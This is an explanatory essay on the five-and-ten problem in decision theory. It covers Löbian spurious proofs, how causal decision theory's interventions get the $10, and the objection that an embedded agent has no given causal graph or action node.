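# Does causal decision theory solve the five-and-ten problem?

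## How can an agent that wants money end up taking the $5?

The five-and-ten problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among its available actions. An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It cares only about money, and it can reason about its own program as well as the rest of the world. It should obviously take the $10, but some natural ways of formalizing such an agent produce one that takes the $5 on the basis of a valid proof. A common reply is that the problem disappears under causal decision theory, on which an agent should choose the action with the best expected causal consequences. Whether that reply works depends on where the agent's reasoning goes wrong.

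In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use the problem to introduce the difficulties of an embedded agent, which is part of the world it reasons about and made of the same parts as the rest of it. They contrast it with someone playing a video game, who sits outside the game and can treat what happens on the screen as a function of the buttons pressed. An embedded agent's own choice is a fact about the world, and a good enough reasoner may be able to work it out before acting.

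The LessWrong wiki entry *5-and-10* gives an informal version of the mistake. The agent supposes that it takes the $5. It knows that it maximises money, so on that supposition the $5 must be worth more than the $10. Therefore it takes the $5. This is not very convincing, since one can reply that an agent shouldn't assume it will choose well while it is still choosing. The formal version doesn't need that assumption, so it is much harder to dismiss.

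### The two programs

Demski and Garrabrant write the situation as a pair of short programs, A for the agent and U for the universe. The output of U is the money the agent ends up with. In plain pseudocode:

```
A():
    until time runs out, look for proofs of sentences like
        "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y"
        (x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10)
    if one of the proofs has x > y:   return 5
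    otherwise:                        return 10

U():
    if A() = 5:    return 5
    if A() = 10:   return 10
```

Each program refers to the other, and A also refers to itself. This is possible because of quining, a standard technique that lets a program contain a description of its own source code. The universe pays out whatever the agent picks. The agent looks for a proof that taking the $5 does better, and takes the $10 if it finds none. With enough time to search, it always finds such a proof and takes the $5, even though the $10 is better.

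Two pieces of logic explain this. The first is the material conditional, the "if A then B" of standard logic, which is false only when A is true and B is false. It is therefore true whenever A is false, so "if Paris is in Spain, then 2 + 2 = 5" counts as true. This convention causes no problems in mathematics, but it makes the conditional a poor way to work out what would happen if A were true. Once the agent has taken the $5, "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" and "if A() = 10 then U() = 10" are both true.

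The second piece is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns formal systems strong enough to do arithmetic, which can therefore express facts about their own proofs. Write □P for "P has a proof in the system". One might expect the system to prove □P → P for every sentence P, because this only amounts to trusting its own proofs. By Löb's theorem, it proves this only for sentences that it can prove anyway. In symbols:

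□(□P → P) → □P

The proof of the theorem uses a self-referential sentence L, which is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". If L has a proof, the system can also prove that L is provable, and these two results together give a proof of P. So □L implies □P. Suppose the system also proves □P → P. Then it proves that □L implies P, which is equivalent to L. So L has a proof, and therefore P does too.

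An explainer on LessWrong, *pitfalls with proofs*, describes a robot called Rob who obeys any proof about what he will do. Let P be "Rob takes the $5". By examining his own design, Rob can prove that if P has a proof, he will obey it and P will be true. This is □P → P, so by Löb's theorem P has a proof, and Rob takes the $5 regardless of how much each bill is worth.

### The proof, line by line

The agent in the five-and-ten problem is less gullible than Rob, since it acts only on proofs about money, but the same argument still works on it. Let P be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0".

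1. Suppose that P has a proof, and that the agent's search is long enough to reach it.
2. P is one of the sentences the agent looks for, with x = 5 and y = 0. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent returns 5. (If the search turns up some other proof with x > y first, the agent returns 5 anyway.)
3. The universe then returns 5 as well. So the first half of P is true in the ordinary way, with both of its parts true.
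4. The agent has not returned 10. So the second half of P, "if A() = 10 then U() = 0", starts from a falsehood and is true for that reason alone.
5. Both halves hold, so P is true. In other words, if P is provable, then P.
6. Steps 1 to 5 rely only on the text of the two programs, and the proof system can go through them itself. So the system proves □P → P.
7. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
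8. The agent finds the proof and returns 5.

The argument depends on the assumption about search time in step 1. Löb's theorem in its usual form puts no limit on the length of proofs, but this agent stops searching after a fixed time. That time must be long enough to find the proof of P, and strictly, the argument also needs a version of the theorem for proofs of bounded length. An agent that gives up before finding the proof takes the $10 by default, so searching longer makes the agent do worse.

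There is no contradiction here. P is true and its proof is valid. The agent's error is to treat "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" as a forecast of what would happen if it took the $10, when the sentence is true only because the agent does not take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof spurious, and they stress that the mistake is stable, since further thought only confirms it.

Whether the error is stable depends on whether it makes the untaken action look good or bad. The *5-and-10* entry also describes an agent that proves it will never take the $5, notes that a falsehood implies anything, concludes that taking the $5 implies an enormous payoff, and takes it. A consistent agent could not do this, because taking the $5 would make what it proved false. In the Löbian version, the $10 looks bad, so the agent doesn't take it, and the conditional stays true.

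### Why not prove the case for the $10?

Demski and Garrabrant first presented the problem in an illustrated post, *Decision Theory* (2018). Several readers there asked whether Löb's theorem shouldn't also prove the mirror sentence, which swaps the roles of the two bills: "if A() = 5 then U() = 0, and if A() = 10 then U() = 10". If so, the agent would take the $10.

It does not, and one of those readers, Eigil Rischel, located the reason after an exchange with another commenter. To return 5, the agent has only to find a proof in favour of 5. To return 10, it has to find no such proof. So a proof of the mirror sentence would not, by itself, make the agent return 10; one would also have to show that no proof in favour of 5 turns up. If the system is consistent, the two kinds of proof can't coexist. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength cannot prove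 its own consistency, so this step is not available from inside. The system never gets as far as "if the mirror sentence is provable, then it is true", and Löb's theorem has nothing to work on. (The mirror sentence is in fact false. The agent takes the $5 and gets $5, not $0.)

The asymmetry thus comes from the agent's code, as Demski agreed in the same thread. If the $5 were the default and the $10 needed a proof, the Löbian argument would make the agent take the $10, though for an equally bad reason. Demski and Garrabrant admit they "slightly cheated" by building in this asymmetry. A fairer agent would accept the first proof it finds that ranks the two actions, whichever one comes out ahead. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10 in this simple universe, because the direct proof that taking the $5 yields 5 and taking the $10 yields 10 is very short.

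That rescue can fail if the universe performs a long and complicated computation before paying out the larger sum, as Vladimir Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, had already pointed out in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). (UDT is updateless decision theory, on which an agent acts as its earlier self would have wanted to commit to acting.) The honest proof has to follow that computation and grows with it, while the spurious proof can ignore the branch and stay about as long as before. An agent that prefers short proofs may then find the spurious one first. Demski worries that the designer of a theorem prover normally treats search order as a matter of efficiency, without considering that it could affect which theorems about the agent are true.

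### Is it just a badly written program?

Another reader of the 2018 post, Ian Televan, doubted that anything had gone wrong. The program is written to return 5 if it finds a certain kind of proof, not to pick the action with the highest payoff, and it finds such a proof.

Demski accepted the description but not the conclusion. An agent's design is supposed to make it do well, but this one makes it take the $5 when the $10 is better. The code also looks reasonable to anyone who hasn't come across spurious proofs, so someone could write it by accident. According to Demski, something like it was once a serious proposal.

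*The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, Fallenstein's technical note from a December 2013 workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a further reason to take this design seriously. Realistic agents can seldom find the best action, let alone prove that it is best. A sensible compromise is to keep a fallback action and depart from it only on a proof that some particular alternative pays more. The program above does essentially this, with the $10 as the fallback and the $5 as the alternative. Fallenstein also points out that an agent avoids the problem if it settles for any action it can prove will earn more than some fixed sum. Such an agent needs a proof only about the action it actually takes, and for that action the "if" part of the conditional is true. The danger arises when an agent has to compare an action it takes with one it does not, using only material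 conditionals.

### The same trouble with probabilities

Changing from proofs to probabilities does not remove the difficulty. A common way to score an action is by the payoff one expects conditional on performing it. For the $10 this requires

Pr(U = 10 | A = 10) = Pr(U = 10 and A = 10) / Pr(A = 10).

If the agent is certain that it will not take the $10, the numerator and denominator are both 0. Since 0/0 is undefined, the agent has no score for taking the $10.

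This kind of certainty is hard to avoid in the standard Bayesian framework, which assigns probability 1 to every logical truth. A deterministic program's output follows logically from its code, so an ideal Bayesian agent that knows its own source code knows its action before it considers its options. More limited reasoners may not know everything that follows from their code, but Demski and Garrabrant note that they can still run into the problem.

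The obvious patch is a little doubt. This makes the fraction defined without making it sensible. Demski and Garrabrant give the case of an agent that is almost sure it always takes the left path. A cosmic ray might hit its circuits and send it right, but then it would be malfunctioning, with plenty of other bad consequences. Conditional on going right, the prospects are awful, and so it goes left. The conditional probability may be quite accurate here, and it is still no guide to what going right on purpose would bring. Nor does doubt reliably block the logical argument: an agent 95% confident that it faces a five-and-ten problem can go wrong in the usual way within that 95%. (Making the agent really try each action now and then is a stronger remedy.)

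Demski and Garrabrant call this kind of error a spurious counterfactual. It is a misleading conclusion about an action the agent doesn't take, and it follows from the agent not taking the action rather than from what the action would cause. The second half of P is one example, and the grim forecast about the right-hand path is another. Such a conclusion can also prevent its own correction, since an agent that never takes the action may never see what it would have led to.

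People take the $10 without trouble. Konstantin Surkov, in a comment copied into the *Decision Theory* thread, asked what in human decision-making resists formalising here. Demski answered that people can have absurd counterfactuals too. Someone who knows they will take the $10, and tries to imagine taking the $5, may conclude that they would have to be blind. This is harmless because the absurd belief is about the worse option. A formal agent can be in the same position with the bills reversed, and keep taking the $5 because of its absurd beliefs about the $10. People mostly seem to avoid this by thinking only of the external consequences and ignoring what they know about themselves. Televan described this as being "selectively blind" to certain details, and Demski agreed that many people share the intuition. Nobody in the exchange could supply a rule for which details to ignore.

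The error is worth understanding even if no machine ever makes it. Demski and Garrabrant say they are not worried that knowledge of their own actions will cause problems for future systems. Their point is that there is still no agreed account of what "would happen if" means, even for an agent that knows everything about its world and only has to pick the larger sum.

### Where the problem came from

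The 2018 program grew out of a series of forum posts. Fallenstein traces the vulnerability to Slepnev's agent design in the August 2010 LessWrong post "What a reduction of 'could' could look like". For each action, that agent tries to prove a sentence of the form "if I do this, my utility is n", then takes the action with the highest n. In March 2012 cousin_it credited Fallenstein with first pointing out that spurious proofs threaten such agents, and gave a worked example. In the example, a rigged proof searcher skips genuine proofs and gives the agent only a proof that the $5 action is best. Löb's theorem guarantees that the searcher will find such a proof.

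The informal puzzle came earlier, in an August 2009 comment by the philosopher Gary Drescher under Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). Drescher imagined an agent with numbered actions, each worth its own number. The agent works out that action 7 is worth 7, then considers action 6 and reasons, "Suppose I choose 6. I maximise utility, and I already have an option worth 7, so 6 must be worth at least 7." Yudkowsky replied within days, in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009), that this mistake was the reason for basing a decision theory on causality. If the agent evaluates a choice as if it were disconnected from its normal causes, it can't infer anything about what 6 is worth from supposing that it picks 6.

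## How does causal decision theory get the $10?

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for a mathematical theory of cause and effect, had already made Yudkowsky's idea precise. Pearl's version uses a causal graph, a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another if the first helps determine the second. Each variable has a mechanism, a rule that computes its value from the variables with arrows into it, possibly with some randomness.

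Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, starts from the usual instruction to maximise expected utility:

EU(x) = Σ P_x(y) × value(y), summed over the possible outcomes y.

Here P_x(y) is the probability that y would come about if the agent did x. Pearl complains that decision theorists have written a great deal about the values and relatively little about P_x(y). Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the ordinary conditional probability P(y | x), which leads to strange choices. A patient would avoid the doctor, because people who see a doctor are more likely to be seriously ill, and someone worried about a storm would tamper with the barometer. Causal decision theory (CDT) instead uses the probability of y after the intervention that Pearl writes as do(X = x).

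### Cutting the arrows

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe how a CDT agent evaluates an action a:

1. Find the action node, the single node that stands for what the agent does.
2. Cut every arrow into that node.
3. Set the node to a.
4. Follow the arrows out of the node and recompute whatever lies downstream. Leave everything else as it was.

The agent does this for each available action and takes the one with the best expected result. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the rule as follows, leaving out any observations the agent has made:

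CDT = the action a that maximises E(V | do(ACT = a)), where V is the value of the outcome.

One can describe steps 2 and 3 as surgery on the diagram or as replacing the action's mechanism with a constant. These are not quite the same operation. Cutting the arrows for do(A = 5) and for do(A = 10) gives the same diagram, and only the constant tells the two apart. Makhija (2026), in *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator*, proved that both operations leave the same dependencies between variables, in models whose mechanisms involve no chance, and checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean. (The operation itself is older than Pearl's notation. *External Validity* (2015) credits economic work by Haavelmo in 1943 and by Strotz and Wold in 1960.)

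Two of Makhija's other results matter for the five-and-ten problem. After an intervention in a graph without loops, the mechanisms and background conditions still fix exactly one value for every variable. An intervention on one variable also can't change anything that isn't downstream of it.

### The five-and-ten graph

For the five-and-ten problem the graph is a short chain:

source code → action A → payoff U

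The mechanism for A is "whatever the source code outputs", and the mechanism for U is "the same number as A". Suppose the agent is certain that its code outputs 5. To evaluate taking the $10, it cuts the arrow from the source code to A, sets A to 10, and recomputes U, getting 10. Setting A to 5 in the same way gives 5. So the agent takes the $10, and it was wrong to be certain that it would take the $5.

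The certainty makes no difference because of what an intervention removes from the calculation. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, define the do-operator by splitting the probability of a whole situation into one factor per node and then deleting the factor for the node under intervention. With s for the source code, the split here is

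P(s, a, u) = P(s) × P(a | s) × P(u | a),

and intervening leaves

P(s, u | do(A = 10)) = P(s) × P(u | A = 10).

The removed middle factor contained everything the agent believes about which action its code will produce. The agent also doesn't have to divide by the probability of taking the $10, so the 0/0 problem with conditioning doesn't arise. The last factor comes from the mechanism for U, which has an output for every input, including inputs that never occur.

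EDT has no such rule, so its defenders need another way to handle actions with probability 0. Yudkowsky and Soares define EDT so that it doesn't consider them. An EDT agent certain of taking the $5 then has only the $5 to choose from. Everitt and colleagues instead require the agent's model to give every action a probability above 0.

The CDT agent imagines an odd situation. Its source code is upstream of its action, so the intervention leaves the code unchanged, and the agent takes the $10 even though its program outputs 5. No real run of the program could look like this, but the situation is consistent because the intervention deletes the rule for A, which linked the action to the code, before it sets A to 10. Only one payoff then follows. In the logical version, the program's text already implies A() = 5, so adding A() = 10 gives a contradiction, from which any payoff follows.

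An agent with accurate self-knowledge will be certain of taking the $10. When it intervenes on its action to consider taking the $5 instead, it again reaches the sensible conclusion that it would have got $5, not that it would have had to be blind.

### Why Löb's theorem doesn't help the $5

The Löbian argument works only on a program that returns 5 once it has proved the misleading sentence, which includes "if A() = 10 then U() = 0". A CDT agent compares the payoffs it gets by intervening, 5 and 10, and returns 10 whatever it has proved about material conditionals, so the argument can't show that the sentence is true. The sentence is false because this agent takes the $10 and gets $10, and a proof system that proves only truths will never prove it.

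On this diagnosis, the five-and-ten problem is a fairly local bug. A commenter on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic*, a forum post, argues that spurious counterfactuals arise because people tried to use the logical "if" as a counterfactual "if" so that they could reuse existing proof systems. The commenter expects almost any other design to avoid the problem, but admits that getting the $10 is therefore little reason to favor any particular one.

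### A cosmic ray

The five-and-ten graph is so simple that conditioning also gives the right answer, as long as every action has nonzero probability. The two methods give different answers when something influences both the action and the payoff. In Soares and Fallenstein's example, which is close to the earlier one about the left and right paths, the agent will take its best option only if cosmic rays hit it, and would then pay a significant sum to have itself reset.

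To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose a ray damages the agent with probability 0.001, and the damage costs $100. The agent models itself as taking the $10 if damaged and the $5 otherwise. The graph has arrows from damage to the action, from damage to the payoff, and from the action to the payoff.

| Method | Chance of damage with the $10 | Value of the $10 | Chance of damage with the $5 | Value of the $5 |
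|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | 1 | 10 − 100 = −$90 | 0 | $5 |
| Intervening | 0.001 | 10 − 0.10 = $9.90 | 0.001 | 5 − 0.10 = $4.90 |

EDT and CDT disagree only about the chance of damage. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, EDT weighs each hidden state s by P(s | a), its probability given the action, while CDT weighs it by its unconditional probability, P(s). Taking the $10 would be strong evidence of damage but wouldn't cause it, so the CDT agent subtracts the same ten cents from the value of each bill for the risk, and the $10 stays $5 ahead.

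As with the two paths, the −$90 is a good forecast but a bad guide to choosing. In his slides *Simpson's Paradox, Actions, Decisions, and Free Will*, Pearl draws the two roles of an act as two graphs. In the first, arrows run into the act from the causes that explain it, so the act is a reaction. In the second, those arrows are missing, and the act is a free decision. Pearl's rule is that people should not use the evidence an act gives about its motives to decide whether to perform it.

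Yudkowsky and Soares consider what happens after the choice, in a case where an agent chooses between a $1 bill and a $100 bill, and anyone hit by a ray must pay for a $1,000 hospital check-up. An EDT agent who believes that she almost always takes the $1 does take it, so her belief stays accurate. She takes the $100 only when a ray has hit her, and then she loses $900 overall. If someone tells a CDT agent that he takes the $100 only when hit, he takes it anyway, and what he was told stops being true. Perhaps the best argument for the reply is that the spurious belief stays true only as long as the agent acts on it, and a CDT agent doesn't.

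### The same idea as a program

The reply also turns up as a repair to the program itself. A post on LessWrong keeps the proof search and changes what the proofs are about. In the original, the universe refers to one fixed agent. In the rewritten version, the universe is a function that accepts any agent as its input, and the agent considers altered copies of itself. Simplified, it runs like this:

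```
A(self):
    until time runs out, look for proofs of sentences like
        "U(self changed to return 5) = x, and
         U(self changed to return 10) = y"
    if one of the proofs has x > y:   return 5
    otherwise:                        return 10

U(agent):
    return whatever the agent returns
```

The change affects only what the agent does in one labelled situation, so an agent facing several decisions can consider altering them one at a time. In that situation, the altered copy returns a constant.

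The Löbian argument fails for the sentence "U(self changed to return 5) = 5, and U(self changed to return 10) = 0". If the sentence had a proof, the agent would find it and return 5, as before. But returning 5 no longer makes the sentence true, because the copy that returns 10 gets $10 whatever the original does, and the sentence contains no "if" statement that would be true just because its first half was false. So the system can't derive the sentence's truth from its provability, which Löb's theorem requires. The agent finds no proof in favour of the $5 and takes the $10. The post's author expects an agent that acts on the shortest proof it finds to behave just as sensibly, but had not run the construction through a theorem prover.

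A commenter agreed that this works for the five-and-ten problem and called it "basically CDT", since the counterfactual is in effect a do() operator. That seems right, because the construction replaces the agent's rule with a constant and leaves the universe as it was, which is how an intervention treats a mechanism. The commenter worried that the construction would then fail on other problems that proof-based versions of updateless decision theory were meant to solve, such as the absent-minded driver, who passes two identical-looking exits and can't remember at either whether it is the first. The driver decides the same way at both exits, so asking what one act causes isn't enough.

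The author answered that the aim was a formalism in which an agent that proves things about itself could solve even the five-and-ten problem, perhaps the easiest decision imaginable, and that it had never been to solve hard decisions. The author also thought the same counterfactuals could be used in other decision theories, and had in mind an extension to updateless decision theory.

The post acknowledges one drawback. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the players can read each other's code, and the repaired agent faces a player that cooperates only if doing so makes the agent cooperate. To evaluate cooperating, the agent imagines this player reading a copy of the agent that always cooperates. The player would defect against the copy, because the copy would cooperate anyway. The agent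 therefore expects defection whatever it does, and defects too. This doesn't weaken the reply on the five-and-ten problem, where no other player reads the agent's code.

### A correct graph with the action marked

All of these calculations depend on having the right causal graph. Suppose we keep the cosmic-ray probabilities but reverse one arrow, so that the action causes the damage. The new graph fits the probabilities just as well, because damage and the $10 still occur together 0.1% of the time and neither occurs without the other. But setting A to 10 now causes the damage and gives −$90, while setting A to 5 gives $5, so a CDT agent takes the $5.

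Pearl's slides have a medical case of the same kind. Of 80 patients, 40 took a drug and 40 did not. Half of the treated patients recovered, compared with 40% of the untreated. Yet treated patients recovered less often than untreated ones among both men (60% against 70%) and women (20% against 30%). If gender influences who takes the drug, intervening to give it leads to a 40% recovery rate and intervening to withhold it leads to 50%, so patients should avoid it. If the two groups differ instead in blood pressure, which the drug affects, patients should take it, even though the figures are the same. The statistics alone don't determine which graph is correct.

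The graph must also have a single node that represents the agent's action, which Soares and Fallenstein state as a requirement of the method. Everitt and colleagues note that the do-operator is undefined until someone has specified a causal graph. In the five-and-ten graph, the action node A was there from the start, with the payoff rule attached to it. The rewritten program's universe also comes with a slot for the agent. In both cases, a person separated the agent's action from the rest of the world before the agent began to reason.

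## Why does an embedded agent have no ready-made causal graph?

An agent inside the world it models has no one to make that separation for it. This is Soares and Fallenstein's first objection to CDT, which they call "underspecified". CDT specifies how to use a causal graph that has an action node, but not how to build one. They grant that the world has causal structure, but object that it doesn't come with a single node for the agent's action. The basic items in an accurate enough model of a machine are transistors or, at a finer grain, subatomic particles. To get an action node, someone has to simplify the model so that one variable represents many of these parts.

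They think this is often possible, but give two cases where it becomes difficult. In the first, the agent has spread itself across several machines. A message from one machine to another is then both an output of the first machine and a step in the agent's own thinking, so it is unclear whether the message belongs in the action node.

In the second, the agent can overheat, and some actions take more computing than others. Suppose, for illustration, that taking the $10 requires a long calculation that does $7 of heat damage, while taking the $5 requires almost none. The $10 is then worth only $3, and the agent should take the $5. If the action node comes at the end of the calculation, the heat is upstream of it. An intervention leaves everything upstream unchanged, so the agent subtracts the same damage from both bills and takes the $10. Putting the node at the start of the calculation fixes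 this, but only a modeller who already knows about the heat would think to do so. Soares and Fallenstein find it plausible that some graph could capture such cases, but they couldn't see how to get one in general, because a model with one node for the action leaves out the transistors that heat up.

*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015), a shorter conference paper, repeats the argument without the overheating case. Neither paper discusses the five-and-ten problem by name, but the shorter one includes a similar problem, in which the actions High, Med and Low lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1. A procedure that searches for proofs of material conditionals has to find the best action for a program that always outputs Low. Since the program provably never outputs Med, there is a proof that if it outputs Med, the outcome is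 worth 3. If the procedure considers Med before High, it recommends Med. Soares and Fallenstein present this as a flaw in proof search and don't connect it to the missing action node.

### The agent-shaped hole

Demski and Garrabrant reach a similar objection from a different starting point. They discuss the five-and-ten problem at length, but not causal graphs. They are puzzled that the correct counterfactuals are so easy to write down from outside, where anyone can see that taking the $10 would bring $10.

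Their explanation is that an outsider describes the problem first, then supplies an agent, and can try a different one if the first does badly. To swap agents, the outsider must already have divided the universe into an agent and a remainder "with a hole for the agent", which they consider most of the work. The agent can't see this hole. It only ever takes one action, so it can't observe how the outcome depends on its action.

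Garrabrant gave a numerical example of this in the thread under the 2018 post. Suppose an agent proves that it will take the $10 with probability 1/2 and that its expected payoff is $7.50. The true expected payoff in dollars is 5 + 5p, where p is the probability of taking the $10, but a constant 7.5, whatever the probability, fits the proved facts equally well. The agent can't determine the function from one pair of values unless it can divide up the universe in a way that lets it replace the action with other values and see what happens.

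Demski connected the five-and-ten problem to the missing boundary about three years after the post, in a reply to Televan. Televan had suggested comparing the agent's program with a copy whose outputs are swapped, and keeping only the conditional payoffs that are consistent with both. This leaves the correct payoffs, $5 for taking the $5 and $10 for taking the $10. Demski answered that an agent that can draw a boundary between itself and its environment has already solved the problem and doesn't need the swapped outputs. The aim was to do decision theory without that boundary, so that the agent uses everything it knows without sorting it into facts about itself and facts about the environment.

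Both sides agree that an agent with a correct boundary takes the $10, but they disagree about whether a theory of choice may take that boundary as given.

### Finding the agent in the universe program

Some variations on the universe program illustrate what an agent needs to know to intervene. The variations don't come from any of these works.

In the original program, U calls A() by name on both of its lines. To find out what taking the $10 would bring, replace each call with 10:

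```
U():
    if 10 = 5:    return 5
    if 10 = 10:   return 10
```

The first test fails, the second succeeds, and U returns 10. Replacing the calls to A with 5 makes U return 5. This find-and-replace intervention is easy because the name A marks the places to change.

Now suppose a programmer replaces each call to the agent in U with the agent's full code. U pays out as before, but the agent's name no longer appears there, so the agent has to recognise the two copies of its code. Suppose it recognises only the second copy, and the code actually outputs 5. When the agent replaces that copy with 10, the first line still runs the original code, gets 5, and returns 5, so taking the $10 appears to bring only $5.

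The programmer can also disguise the code:

```
U():
    run a long calculation that ends in 1 or 2, and call the result k
    return 10 / k
```

The long calculation is the agent's program rewritten in another language, with 1 standing for the $10 bill and 2 for the $5 bill. The payoffs are the same, but the agent now has to find the calculation and work out what its results stand for. If it finds k but inserts its own labels, k = 10 gives $1 and k = 5 gives $2, so it takes the $5. An agent that intervenes in the wrong way can therefore fail the five-and-ten problem even when Löb's theorem is not involved.

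Looking for code with the same output as the agent isn't enough either. A() takes no input, so if it outputs 10, it matches anything else that produces a 10, including the 10 in "10 / k".

A graph-based version of updateless decision theory has to find every place where the agent's algorithm runs. Soares and Fallenstein question whether it could recognise the algorithm in another player's program if that program were written in an unfamiliar programming language or deliberately obscured. They think CDT has an easier job, because it needs to locate only the agent's physical action. In the universe program this advantage mostly disappears, because there is no physics apart from the code.

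The proof-searching agent doesn't have this difficulty. As Soares and Fallenstein point out, a proof of what follows from "A() = 10" identifies the agent implicitly, however the environment happens to contain it. This was a reason to build agents around the logical "if", beyond the convenience of existing proof systems. But that "if" is a material conditional, which is useless for actions the agent doesn't take. Interventions can handle those actions, but only if the agent knows where it is in the environment.

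### Don't real machines have definite outputs?

Real robots don't have their code disguised as part of the laws of physics, so their hardware might seem to settle the question. Abe Dillon, another commenter on the 2018 post, argued that input and output channels must be well defined at some point, since a processor has a definite number of pins and a person has a definite number of motor neurons. On his view, you can't strictly lift a box. You can only move your arms, or perhaps only change the voltage on some neurons, and the box may go up as a result. Dillon therefore identified the agent with the set of things it directly controls.

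A commenter called dxu replied that physics contains no such channels. A computer's outputs are arrangements of matter like any others, and nothing marks them as outputs. The machine and the rest of the world can also affect each other in other ways. An agent that believes it touches the world only through its official channels has no reason to protect its own hardware. It will also ignore the heat it gives off, even if another agent could learn something from that heat.

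Dillon answered that channels are an abstraction, but abstractions can be perfectly good. Engineers use the ideal gas law every day although no real gas obeys it, and people ignore the 30 watts that leak from their heads when they plan their day. dxu accepted this for people but not for advanced machines that deal with one another, and maintained that the abstraction fails in some circumstances.

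Dillon seems right about the ordinary five-and-ten problem. If the money depends only on which bill a robot's gripper closes on, then intervening on the gripper, the motor or the pins gives the same payoffs, because all the relevant effects pass through each of them. In the overheating case, not all of the relevant effects do, so it matters where one intervenes. Even if the pins are definite, an agent whose model of the world contains a thousand processors still has to work out which processor's pins are its own.

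### Can the designer supply the graph?

The people who build an agent usually know which output pins are its own, and they can write the action node into its model. Everitt and colleagues do this for an agent that is explicitly part of its environment. Their model has a node for the agent's action and another for its observation at each step. A hidden state, which includes facts the agent doesn't know about itself, can influence all of these nodes. The environment may even alter the agent's algorithm, so that the agent does something it didn't plan. CDT still works in this setting, so being embedded doesn't by itself make CDT fail. But Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent receives an accurate model, because they want to study problems of planning rather than poor modelling.

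This assumption is often good enough in practice, for example for an engineer who wants a robot to pick up the larger bill. Soares and Fallenstein note that many narrow AI systems already use CDT implicitly, in the form of decision networks, and they accept that treating the action as a single node may be fine as a computational shortcut.

What remains unexplained is how the designer knew where to cut. The agent would need the same knowledge whenever its situation outgrew the graph, for instance if it moved part of its computation to a new machine. The equations that describe the world don't contain this knowledge, as Pearl (2009), in *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*, shows with a small example. Take a device that doubles X to get Y and another that adds 1 to Y to get Z:

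Y = 2X, Z = Y + 1.

To set Y to 0, delete the first equation, since it is the one that determines Y. Then Z = 1. But the same facts can be written as

X = Y/2, Y = Z − 1.

Now the second equation is the one for Y. Deleting it and setting Y to 0 gives X = 0 and leaves Z undetermined. The two pairs are algebraically equivalent, and only the diagram of the devices shows which equation to delete. The five-and-ten payoff rule has the same ambiguity. If U = A is the mechanism for the payoff U, then setting A to 10 makes U equal 10. If we instead write the rule as A = U and treat it as the mechanism for A, the intervention deletes it and leaves U undetermined.

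In the lecture that forms the epilogue to *Causality*, Pearl says that if a model includes the entire universe, "causality disappears because interventions disappear", since nothing is left outside to intervene. Scientists avoid this by studying one piece of the universe and treating the rest as background. Pearl adds that the choice of piece can determine the direction of causation. For example, in a drawing by Descartes of a person's eye and hand, someone studying the object in view would find that moving the hand changes the angle of a light ray, while someone studying the brain would find that the light ray makes the hand move.

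It is harmless for a scientist to separate out a piece of the world to study, because the scientist stands outside that piece. An embedded agent could try to do the same by leaving itself out of its model, which is the boundary Demski had in mind. Pearl assumes that someone can separate out the piece but gives no rule for doing it.

Drescher, whose numbered actions were an early form of the five-and-ten problem, objected that "Pearl's formalism models free will rather than mechanical choice". The steps of a machine's program cause its choice, and an intervention ignores those causes. In the talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009), Drescher argued that choosing is itself a mechanical process. An agent in a fully deterministic virtual world can work out that going right would lead to fruit and going left would take it off a cliff, and go right for that reason. Its program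 settled the outcome in advance, but the comparison still produced the action. The agent therefore needs some relation of the form "what would be the case if". Drescher doubted that either Pearl's version or the philosopher David Lewis's was the right one for making choices, but the talk offered no formal replacement.

*Interventionist decision theory without interventions* raises a related worry about an act that is fully determined by its causes. Schwarz argues that if the act leaves no room for chance or error, nothing could count as intervening on it in the technical sense. Yet robots still face decisions, and decision theory shouldn't require them to have a kind of freedom that almost nobody thinks they have. The objection doesn't affect the mathematics, since one can still delete an equation and compute the result, but it leaves open what the altered model represents.

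### Causal decision theory without graphs

Causal graphs are not essential to CDT. Allan Gibbard and William Harper stated it in 1978 using counterfactual conditionals, which are sentences about what would happen if something were the case, and Lewis's version also relies on them. In the notation of Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, "x □→ o" means that if the agent did x, outcome o would result. The agent then maximises

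EU(x) = Σ Pr(x □→ o) × value(o), summed over the possible outcomes o.

This formula contains no nodes or arrows, so the underspecification argument doesn't apply to it directly. It does need an account of when a counterfactual is true, and Gallow shows that standard accounts have trouble if the laws of nature are deterministic. Suppose the agent in fact takes the $5. Three things seem true of the case in which it takes the $10 instead:

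1. No law of nature would have been broken.
2. The initial conditions of the universe would have been the same.
3. Something would have been different.

The laws and the initial conditions together fix everything that happens. So if both would have been the same, everything would have been the same, and the third claim is false. Standard accounts therefore have to reject one of the three claims. Lewis rejects the first and holds that a small miracle would have occurred. Cian Dorr rejects the second and holds that the past would have been different all the way back.

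Neither choice causes trouble in the plain five-and-ten problem. A tiny miracle in the circuits, or a slightly different early universe, leads to the agent taking the $10 and getting $10. The trouble starts when money depends on the miracle itself. Gallow adapts the following bets from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, for an agent who is certain that miracles never happen:

| | No miracle | Miracle |
|---|---|---|
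| Bet a | $10 | $0 |
| Bet b | $1 | $11 |

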